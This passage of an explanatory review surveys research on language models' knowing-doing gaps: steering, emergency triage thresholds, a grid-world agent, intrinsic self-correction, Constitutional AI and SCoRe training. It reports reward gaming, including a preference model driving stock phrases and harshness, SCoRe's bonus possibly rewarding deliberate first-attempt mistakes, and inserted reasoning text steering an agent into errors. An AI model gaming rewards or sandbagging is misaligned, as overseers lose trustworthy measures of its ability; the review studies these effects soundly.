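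The failures of concept and feature steering are weak evidence about whether steering can work in general. Concept steering was tested on a model with no demonstrated knowledge of hazards, and feature steering used a poor autoencoder and an edit that may not have taken effect. A difference-in-means direction did help at higher strengths. Its net gain rose from 0 to 10 to 15 as α went from 1 to 5 to 10, the highest strength tested. Basu and colleagues stopped there, while the gain was still rising, whereas Li and colleagues raised α until their truthfulness score peaked and fell.

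They also list remedies they did not try, such as steering several layers at once, retraining the model, or having the probe refer suspicious cases to a person. The last of these would first need a test on real messages, because few of those contained a hazard.

### Where a model draws the line

A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still miss emergencies if it sends only the clearest cases to hospital. The remedy then is to lower the level of risk at which it sends a patient there. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on the cases from an earlier evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, in which Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that the service failed to send people to hospital in more than half of the emergencies.

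Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. A decision-maker who wants to minimize total cost should refer a patient whenever

*p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN),

where *C*_FP is the cost of an unnecessary referral and *C*_FN the cost of a missed emergency. If a miss is ten times as costly, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The researchers could therefore work backward from a model's decisions to the costs that its behavior implied.

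GPT-5-mini (which reportedly powered ChatGPT Health), GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 ranked patients with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. When the prompt said that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, GPT-5-mini sent roughly 50% more emergencies to hospital without making more unnecessary referrals. In a larger set with less clear-cut cases, the AUROCs were 0.88 to 0.94, and the increase in emergencies sent to hospital was about 30%, with slightly more unnecessary referrals.

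This approach needs no access to activations and, unlike steering with an unexplained α, makes the trade-off between misses and false alarms explicit. But it worked poorly in the smallest models with reasoning switched off, whose decisions hardly changed with the stated costs, so it might not help a model like Qwen 2.5 7B. Basu and colleagues tried a safety reminder in the prompt only on Steerling. The threshold also doesn't explain all of ChatGPT Health's misses, because GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught more emergencies at the same false-alarm rate.

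The evidence for near-perfect ranking is also weaker than it looks, because all 64 emergencies in the main analysis are variants of four vignettes, two about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four vignettes, without the variations, to six newer models. The models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original multiple-choice prompt, 50% when they answered patient-style messages in free text, and 21% when they answered those messages with a single letter.

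Much of the jump came from scoring. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage told the patient to seek care the same day, which the language models acting as judges classified as "within 24–48 hours". In another test, on an asthma case, the format changed the outcome in the opposite direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers and in none of 25 multiple-choice ones. Basu and colleagues avoided multiple choice and counted "same day" as a detection, so neither problem directly affects their results. But both show how much a measured gap can depend on answer format and scoring.

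### Evidence that does not change the answer

Newer models still have trouble using the medical information they are given. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on conversations between a triage nurse and a patient. Language models generated 425 of these conversations from hospital records, and emergency clinicians wrote another 50. Each model assigned one of five urgency levels after the first four turns, which contain the patient's main complaint, and again at four later points.

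Agreement with the correct levels hardly improved after those first four turns, and sometimes fell. Deleting later turns made almost no difference, while deleting the opening turns changed the results at every later point. Turning on the models' reasoning did not help. In a separate test on 50 of the generated conversations, models and three expert clinicians could choose when to commit to a level. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.295. The clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94, so the conversations contained enough information for a good decision.

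Srirag and colleagues argue that the models extract the later evidence but fail to integrate it. In the four open models, the average surprisal (−ln *p*) of the correct triage level rose by 0.74 to 1.82 over the conversation, so its probability typically fell to between a half and a sixth of its starting value. The evidence that the models extract the later evidence is weaker. Two models listed warning signs in the later turns, and the signs that both listed were more common in urgent cases, but this does not show that the models recognized what the signs implied for urgency.

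*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports a much smaller gap in cancer care. In 3.1–9.1% of items, a model's reasoning mentioned the correct next step but its final decision did not include it. The true gap may be even smaller, because mentioning an option among several is weak evidence that the model judged it to be right.

### An agent in a grid world

Physicians can disagree about the right answer in triage, and scorers can misread a model's advice. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using a puzzle whose best moves are known. The agent, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, receives a text drawing of a 9 × 9 grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. At each step it writes out its reasoning and moves left, right, up or down. It must fetch the key before it can pass the door.

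The researchers trained probes to read the agent's position, and whether it held the key and the door was open. They also fitted a value *g* to each situation so that the agent's own moves looked as sensible as possible. The belief-action gap is the value lost by choosing move *a* instead of the best one,

*R* = max_{*a*′} E[*g*(*s*, *a*′)] − E[*g*(*s*, *a*)].

Here *g*(*s*, *a*) is the value of the situation that move *a* leads to from *s*, and E averages over the situations that are possible according to the probe. In the paper's example, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47. Moving up has an expected value of 3.95, so the gap is 1.48.

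Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the agent had to answer immediately to 0.268 after reasoning. Better information about the grid does not seem to explain the improvement, because the probes were less accurate after reasoning. The measure is rough. The fitted values predicted only 29% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing, so some of the measured gap probably reflects errors in the values. In three decisions, the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked, that the way was blocked. These cases are more direct evidence, but three is too few to say how common this is.

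Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the agent's choice by editing activations at up to the last 12 tokens of its reasoning. A probe on these activations predicted how decided the agent was, but the length of the reasoning alone predicted it almost as well. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal size. Replacing a small part of the activations with those from another decision never produced the intended move.

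Replacing the activations at all 12 tokens worked better. At the best layer tested, it changed the move in 25.0% of cases and produced the other decision's move in 20.8%, so most changes were the intended ones. This suggests that the information determining the choice is spread more widely across the activations than a single direction can capture. Replacement is not a practical correction method because it requires a second run in which the agent already prefers the desired move. The null result for steering is hard to interpret because no direction is known to steer this model successfully and the researchers tested only some layers and kinds of edit.

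Changing the reasoning text had a much larger effect. The researchers added a sentence where the agent seems to double-check the grid and declares its second choice correct. The agent switched to that move whenever it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the move only 9.6% of the time. The double-checking sentence endorsed the second choice whether or not it was a good move, so the experiment shows that text can redirect the agent, including toward a mistake.

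## Asking a model to check and revise its answer

The sentence that Okcu and colleagues added to their agent's reasoning sometimes improved its moves and sometimes made them worse. Asking a model to review its own answer also works through text, so it can also make the answer worse.

In the usual loop, the model answers a question, is prompted to critique its answer, and is then prompted to answer again using the critique. The loop can repeat until the model finds no fault in its answer or the number of rounds reaches a set limit. When the loop uses no outside feedback, it is called intrinsic self-correction.

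Suppose Tom has three boxes of 12 eggs, drops one box, and breaks 5 of the eggs in it, leaving 36 − 5 = 31 unbroken. If the model first subtracts the whole box and answers 24, its critique may be that only 5 eggs broke, and the revised answer will be 31. But if the model first answers 31, its critique may be that Tom dropped a whole box, and the revised answer will be 24. Both critiques are fluent and cite a real detail. To tell the good one from the bad one, the model has to rely on the same understanding of the question that produced its first answer.

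The arithmetic is harder on good models than on poor ones. If a model gets a share *a* of its answers right, corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and disrupts a share *d* of the right ones, its accuracy after revision is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *ad*,

which is an improvement only if *c*/*d* > *a*/(1 − *a*). A model that is right half the time gains if it corrects its errors at a higher rate than it disrupts its right answers. A model that is right 95% of the time has to correct errors at more than 19 times that rate.

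### Finding, locating and fixing an error

To repair an answer, a model must notice that something is wrong, find the faulty step and fix it. Much of the evidence suggests that models fail at the first two steps. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT gave the feedback "everything looks good" on 94% of its own solutions to grade-school math problems, although about 25% of its answers were wrong. If both figures describe the same answers, ChatGPT raised no objection to at least three quarters of its errors. When an outside source told the models which answers were wrong, the gain from revision rose from almost nothing to more than 5 points.

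Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested separately whether models could find mistakes and whether they could fix them. The models generally struggled to find logical mistakes, even in unambiguous cases, but their performance improved across five reasoning tasks when the researchers told them where the mistake was. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models have trouble locating a mistake in a student's solution even when given a correct solution.

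Small models may also fail to correct their errors. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, gave eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own wrong reasoning together with the correct answer. Each model wrote a hint that did not reveal the answer, then tried the question again using the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, and a fresh attempt without a hint might have produced part of that gain. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, since the models tended to repeat themselves or add irrelevant statements.

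### Self-Refine and its critics

Madaan and colleagues popularized the loop. In one of their examples, a program adds the numbers from 1 to *N* one at a time. The model's critique says the code is slow because it uses brute force and recommends the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2, which the revised program uses. They ran up to four rounds on seven tasks. The table shows GPT-4's scores, in percent, on five of them.

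| Task | GPT-4 alone | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue responses | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Sentences that must include many given words | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Grade-school math | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The two dialogue scores add up to 100 because they are shares of head-to-head comparisons. GPT-4's revised response won about three-quarters of the time, which shows a clear preference but doesn't mean the revised responses were three times as good. Math scores hardly improved.

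Some of the gain came from making a second attempt rather than from the critique. On inventing acronyms, GPT-3.5 scored 41.6% without revising, 48.0% when it revised without feedback, and 56.4% when it revised with specific feedback. The critique mattered much more for reversing sentiment, where ChatGPT scored 43.2% with specific feedback, 31.2% with generic feedback, and 0% with no feedback.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined reports that the loop also worked on reasoning. They found that earlier studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and GPT-4's rose from 82.0% to 85.5%.

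Random guessing would do about as well as the models' revisions. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, and the models had up to two rounds of revision. Two random guesses among the four remaining options would fix half of the errors, raising GPT-3.5 to 87.9% and GPT-4 to 91.0%. GPT-4 did worse than guessing, probably because it tended to keep its first answer.

Without the correct answers to guide revision, accuracy mostly fell. The table shows accuracy in percent on GSM8K and CommonSenseQA before revision and after one and two rounds. GPT-3.5 answered the full test sets and the other models 200 questions from each.

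| Model | GSM8K: first answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | CommonSenseQA: first answer | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Huang and colleagues tried three critique prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. The wording affected accuracy, but none of the prompts raised it above that of the first answer. They attribute the sharp drop on CommonSenseQA to the wrong options, which often look somewhat relevant, so asking the model to look for problems pushes it toward another option.

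Huang and colleagues also questioned one of Self-Refine's successes. The task was to write a sentence that includes many given words, and Madaan and colleagues' first prompt explained the requirements less fully than their feedback prompt did. When Huang and colleagues moved the fuller instructions into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8%, and the loop then lowered the score to 75.1% while using seven calls. Much of the apparent benefit of correction had come from the fuller instructions.

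Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed this literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no study in which a model corrected itself on general tasks using only feedback that it or another model was prompted to write. Correction did work when the feedback came from a reliable outside source, after large-scale fine-tuning (covered in the next section), and on a few tasks that suit it exceptionally well.

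### Tasks that suit revision

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked what makes a task suitable for self-correction. They tested five newer models on six benchmarks without outside feedback. The clearest case was SAT, where the model must make each variable true or false so that a logical formula holds. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. For example, setting A to false and B to true in "(A or not B) and (B or C)" makes the first part false, so the formula fails.

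The other benchmarks in the table are the multiple-choice part of BBEH (a set of hard reasoning puzzles) and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert knowledge. Each cell gives corrections, then disruptions, as percentages of all questions.

| Model | SAT | BBEH multiple choice | HLE multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 / 2.1 | 8.5 / 9.8 | 9.0 / 6.0 |
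| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 12.8 / 13.3 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 7.0 / 3.3 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 / 0.4 | 15.5 / 9.8 | 15.5 / 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 or, on HLE, 2.5) | 3.0 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 2.9 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

On SAT, revision removed about two thirds of the errors and made almost no right answers wrong. On HLE, it mostly replaced one guess with another. Claude Haiku first answered 11% of the questions correctly, then abandoned more than three quarters of those right answers. Its overall score still rose by 2.5 points because it had so few right answers to lose.

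Stav and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy the answers to each BBEH subtask are to verify. Subtasks with higher ratings gained more from revision (a rank correlation of 0.65). Indiscriminate revision can also make results worse on tasks with no single right answer. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

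They did not compare the loop with other ways of spending the same number of calls, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation. Self-revision can also fail on tasks where answers are easy to check. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested one round of Self-Refine on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24 and anyone can check a solution with simple arithmetic. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 17% to 34%, but GPT-4o-mini's fell from 39% to 26% and that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 85% to 52%. R1 corrected 5% of its answers and changed 38% from right to wrong.

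Wan and colleagues' own method has the model restate the task as a list of its variables and constraints, then solve it again, without asking for a critique. Over five tasks, this raised GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy from 30% to 54% and R1's from 69% to 72%. Wan and colleagues were testing their own method, but the result agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that a clearer statement of the task can help more than a critique of the answer.

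*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains from intrinsic correction, particularly on complex tasks with several reasoning steps, and steadier gains when the model can consult outside sources. The gains from intrinsic correction conflict with Huang and colleagues' results, and averages over many models and methods can hide losses like R1's.

### The source of the error

A model may miss an error in its own answer that it would catch in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests this by planting the same mistake in either the model's reply or the user's message. In one example, the model continued a reply to "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" that already gave the answer as 3, and it ended the reply without comment. When the 3 was in the user's message instead, the model politely corrected the user.

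Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

1 − *P*(correct | error in the model's reply) / *P*(correct | error in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the share of its accuracy that it loses when a mistake is in its own reply instead of the user's message. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. The errors were planted in problems ranging from trivial sums to multi-step math.

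Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched off went from 4.5% correct to 79.3%, not far from the 89.4% it reached with reasoning on. Tsui attributes the blind spot to typical fine-tuning data, which contain almost no examples of self-correction for models to learn from. In four of the ordinary datasets he examined, the typical example contained no word like "Wait" or "However", whereas typical examples in two large collections of reasoning text contained 30 and 170 such words.

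Every answer in these tests contained an error, so the tests cannot show how often checking disrupts correct answers. The planted errors also exaggerate the problem. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. They demonstrably had the knowledge to catch those errors, but may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

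Steering can produce a similar effect. Tsui computed the difference in mean activations between errors in the model's reply and the same errors in the user's message. Subtracting this direction at one layer made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B correct more of the errors in their own replies, while random directions of equal size generally changed little. When the steering was too strong, Llama's accuracy on the easiest questions fell back from 48.6% to 27.3%. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

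Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, studied agents, whose software labels each piece of text as the agent's own thought, a user's message, a tool's result or a stored memory. They placed a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, among the agent's thoughts and kept only the problems where the agent did not object. They then asked the agent to check its reasoning, either unchanged or with the claim repeated word for word under another label. The table shows how often four models explicitly rejected the claim in math problems. Each open model was tested on 30 problems, and GPT-4o on somewhat fewer.

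| Model | Claim only in own thoughts (%) | Claim repeated as a memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.7 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 83.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.3 | 93.3 |

The best label significantly increased rejections in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, by 23 to 93 percentage points. When Chen and colleagues instead repeated the claim among Qwen's own thoughts, rejections rose by only 6.7 points, which suggests that the label did not work just by drawing attention to the claim. Warning Qwen that its earlier thoughts might contain errors did not work either. With three such warnings, it rejected between 0% and 23% of the claims.

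Relabeling hardly changed the accuracy of the models' final answers, because they often worked out the correct result without mentioning the false claim. The labels may matter more in other circumstances. On problems that Qwen had originally solved, it adopted a false claim as its final answer about 83% of the time when the claim was among its own thoughts, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. However, adding one sentence that told Qwen to treat the memory as true raised the rate from 3.3% to 70%.

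### Revision inside the chain of thought

Reasoning models already revise as they write their chain of thought, and they do well on planted errors. Tsui found that their blind spot was small and sometimes negative. In a small check, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 rejected every false claim regardless of its label.

Reasoning models seldom reverse their own mistakes. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 math solutions from each of eight reasoning models. They used another model to mark each point where the reasoning arrived at a possible answer, and treated everything after the first such point as reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and mostly fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 16.8–47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4–3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy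 problems than on hard ones, though reflection would be more useful on the hard ones.

This method misses corrections that a model makes before it reaches a first answer, such as catching a slip in the middle of a calculation. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) looked at that earlier stage and found that when the first reasoning step is wrong, the final answer usually is too. Hard questions could cause both errors, so the link does not prove that the wrong first step causes the wrong answer.

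Planted errors should be easier for a model to catch than its own. A planted claim like 5 × 16 = 96 conflicts with what the model would have computed, so recomputing exposes it. A model's own mistake often comes from a misunderstanding that is still there when it checks.

Reflection is also unreliable when the rules are explicit. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) asked models to write new puzzles for a test of careful thinking, without copying existing ones, and then to reflect on their failures and try again. Revision raised every model's pass rate, but 85.36% of 567 attempts repeated the same kind of failure. Reasoning models showed no sign of an advantage, gaining 3.6 points on average while the others gained 11.1. In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini mentioned the rule against copying in its reasoning and still chose an existing puzzle, a small knowing-doing gap within a single text.

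More demanding prompts may help. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that most reflection after an answer is shallow self-monitoring, and that explicitly prompting for richer reflection fixed 69.3% of the cases where self-correction had previously failed. This figure covers only those failures, so it also leaves out correct answers that revision makes wrong.

The critique loop does little to improve a reasoning model's answers. In Wan and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3-mini changed 11.2% of its Game of 24 answers from wrong to right and the same share from right to wrong. Gemini Pro gained the least of the models Stav and colleagues tested on BBEH's open-ended questions, rising from 80.9% to 82.3%, perhaps because it had already made the easy corrections while reasoning.

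### Style and harmful content

Moral self-correction means having a model revise its answers to make them less toxic or biased. Liu, Mao and colleagues studied it mainly in Zephyr-7B, a small open model, in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025). They repeated a general instruction, such as to avoid stereotypes, for five or ten rounds, without asking the model for a critique. Performance improved and then stabilized on all the tasks they tried. Removing toxicity from generated text took about six rounds on average, while performance at resisting bias and harmful requests reached its best level in the first round and stayed there.

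In the first round, Liu and colleagues added the instruction to the original question, so the model had no earlier answer to revise. The gain in that round shows that the instruction works, rather than that the model corrected itself. Huang and colleagues found a similar effect when they improved the first prompt. The later rounds of detoxification are better evidence for revision.

Liu and colleagues also used a probe trained on toxic comments to track the model's activations from round to round. With repeated moral instructions, the activations settled on the non-toxic side. When they inserted an immoral instruction in rounds 2, 5 and 8, the activations immediately moved toward toxicity, even after several moral rounds. The model seems to follow the latest instruction rather than apply a standard of its own. They also found that its answers became less variable over the rounds and argue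 that this explains the convergence. But each round's prompt contained all the earlier answers, and copying them would also make the answers less variable.

Revision works better here because the fault is usually visible in the answer. The model can recognize an insult, a stereotype or a missing keyword by reading the text, whereas to find a mistake in a calculation it has to do the calculation again. Chua and colleagues also found that the answer may reveal what a disguised request concealed, so reviewing the answer can catch problems that checking the prompt would miss.

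Changing a good answer also does less harm when it is a friendly reply, because there are many good ways to write one, whereas almost any change to a correct number makes it wrong. But a model told to look for harm may object to harmless answers, and Liu and colleagues' toxicity measurements would not detect that.

### The cost in tokens

One round of critique and revision takes three calls to the model instead of one, and two rounds take five. In Self-Refine, Madaan and colleagues also include the earlier answers and critiques in each revision prompt, which makes the prompts longer. Suppose a question has 100 tokens, each answer 300 and each critique 200. To answer once, the model reads 100 tokens and writes 300. With two rounds of revision, it reads 2,600 and writes 1,300, not counting the instructions. Most of the benefit comes early. Averaged over three models, Self-Refine's score for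 including required words rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after the first round, 46.7 after the second and 49.7 after the third.

The same amount of computation could instead be used to generate several independent answers and take a majority vote, a method called self-consistency. Huang and colleagues compared this with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticized one another's answers to GSM8K problems. When each method used nine answers in total, debate scored 83.0% and voting scored 88.2%, while a single answer scored 76.7%. Each copy in the debate received the others' answers as outside input, so changing the source of the answers was not enough to make criticism as useful as a vote.

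Reasoning models can save tokens by reflecting less. Kang and colleagues cut off the chain of thought after a few plausible answers had appeared, which removed 24.5% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy by at most 2.9%. Voting and early stopping both require answers that software can compare, such as numbers. Dialogue responses and summaries can't be compared this way, so a critique may be worth its extra tokens.

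## Training on a model's own critiques and scores

A critique loop requires several calls to the model for every question, and its corrections are lost when the conversation ends. Developers can instead run the loop once over many prompts and train the model on the results, so that later answers improve without the extra calls. They can also use a probe's scores as a reward in reinforcement learning. In both cases, errors in the critiques or scores also end up in the model's weights.

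### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels of harmful answers. Human guidance about harm came from a short list of written principles, called a constitution, and a few worked examples.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" (2022) started with a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. When asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, the model recommended an app that it had made up. The researchers then used a standard prompt to ask it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it replied that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When told to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advised against hacking and warned of legal trouble. The model could therefore recognize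 the harm in an answer it had just given. Training it only for helpfulness had probably widened the gap between the harm it could recognize and the harm it avoided.

Bai and colleagues repeated the procedure on 182,831 prompts designed to draw harmful answers. The answer to each prompt went through four rounds of critique and revision, each using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the prompts and revised answers, leaving out the critiques and original answers. To preserve helpfulness, they also trained it on the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts. The resulting model answers in the style of the revisions without first writing a draft and critique. Its fine-tuning data don't include the principles, whereas deliberative alignment teaches a model the rules.

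### Learning from its own comparisons

The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. For the wifi question, one might be a curt refusal and the other an explanation of the problem with a suggestion to ask the neighbor for access. Another language model, the feedback model, reads both answers and a principle, such as an instruction to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities it gives to answers "A" and "B" become the label for that pair.

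Bai and colleagues used these labels, together with human comparisons of helpfulness, to train a preference model that can score any answer. The scores served as the reward in reinforcement learning. In one variant, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. This pushed its probabilities for each choice close to 0% or 100%, and the assistant trained on them gave extreme answers until the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

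Crowdworkers compared the models in live conversations, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The model trained only on rewritten answers was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than one trained on human judgments of both helpfulness and harm, and it was less helpful than either. After reinforcement learning, it was significantly less harmful than all of these models and lost little helpfulness. Step-by-step feedback made it slightly less harmful and slightly less helpful.

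The comparison with human feedback is somewhat biased toward the new method. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were harmless. The human-feedback model had learned from older comparisons that probably rewarded evasive answers, so the crowdworkers were partly judging it by a standard that contradicted its training data.

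Training for too long made the assistant harsh toward users. It also added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts, because the preference model gave these phrases high scores. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

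### Revision without critiques

Bai and colleagues also tried skipping the critique and asking the model directly for a revision. They scored the results with a preference model trained on human judgments of harm. Critiques clearly improved the revisions of smaller models. For large models, revisions scored about the same with or without critiques, though those with critiques always scored slightly higher.

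The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In a shoplifting example, the second revision already called stealing "unethical and illegal", but the third critique said the answer should mention that theft is illegal. The fourth critique said this might be too intense for young children, whom the user had never mentioned, and the fourth revision dropped the point about the law. So in large models, most of the improvement seems to come from the instruction to remove harmful content. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that fuller task instructions improved answers more than critiques did.

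The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Further revisions raised the harmlessness score and lowered the helpfulness score. Using more principles did not change the harmlessness score, but it made the revisions more varied, which helps reinforcement learning explore different answers.

The later paper *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) makes the standard for judging answers easier to adjust. It fine-tunes a model on the answers that a rubric-based reward model picks as the best of several candidates. The researchers can change the reward for political questions, harmful requests or flattering feedback, then train a separate model for each setting. They also test whether a bias in the reward model carries over to the trained models. Constitutional AI has the same risk, because its labels come from a language model's preferences.

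### Why fine-tuning on corrections fails

Errors in mathematics are harder to spot than harmful text, and models that revise their solutions often replace right answers with wrong ones. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to fix this through training in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their models answer a problem, receive a prompt saying there might be an error in the solution, and answer again. The prompt is the same whether or not the first answer was right.

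Kumar and colleagues first tried fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on its own corrections. STaR keeps only the cases in which the model changed a wrong answer to a right one, while Pair-SFT pairs a wrong answer with a separately written right answer to the same problem. The table compares these methods with the model before fine-tuning, the Self-Refine loop, and SCoRe, the method they developed. All figures are percentages of 500 test problems from MATH, a set of competition problems.

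| Method | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Corrections | Disruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Self-Refine | 52.8 | 51.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, with right answers left unchanged | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, with right answers left unchanged | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
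| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Every STaR example shows a wrong answer becoming right, so the model had no examples of when to leave an answer alone, and it changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. Kumar and colleagues then added examples in which a right answer stays right. This prevented most of those errors, but it also taught the models to change very little. The Pair-SFT model trained this way never turned a wrong answer into a right one, or a right answer into a wrong one.

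Fine-tuning also changes the model's first answers, so the mistakes it learned to fix are no longer the ones it makes. Kumar and colleagues found that, as training went on, a Pair-SFT model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model but worse at correcting its own. Similarly, Pair-SFT raised the model's success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, close to SCoRe's 60.6%, but when the model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

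### The two stages of SCoRe

Reinforcement learning solves the problem of outdated mistakes, because the model practices on answers it has just written. But when Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded correct second attempts, both attempts improved, and the second did not improve more than the first. On the training problems, the model could earn the full reward either by correcting its mistakes or by getting the answer right the first time and repeating it, and it learned to repeat its first answer.

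SCoRe discourages the model from repeating its first answer. Its first stage rewards only the second attempt and penalizes the model if its first attempts drift from the original model's. The penalty uses KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Since the first attempts cannot improve much, the model has to revise them to increase its reward.

The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress,

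*b* = α (*r*₂ − *r*₁),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. Suppose α is 2. Two right attempts earn 2 in total, and two wrong ones earn 0. Going from right to wrong earns 1 − 2 = −1, and going from wrong to right earns 1 + 2 = 3.

With these numbers, a model gets more reward for failing first and then succeeding than for being right twice, so it could in theory learn to make deliberate mistakes on its first attempt. There is no sign that it did, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with and without the bonus. The bonus raised second-attempt accuracy from 62.6% to 64.4%.

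### How much SCoRe gained

The untrained model lost 11.2 points when it revised, and the SCoRe model gained 4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of those, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones (disruptions) and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers (corrections). SCoRe mainly taught the model to leave right answers alone, and the model still left more than 85% of its wrong answers unfixed. The 4.4-point gain is unlikely to be luck. On 500 problems, the percentages amount to 29 corrections and 7 disruptions, and a split that uneven would occur about one time in 3,000 if both were equally likely.

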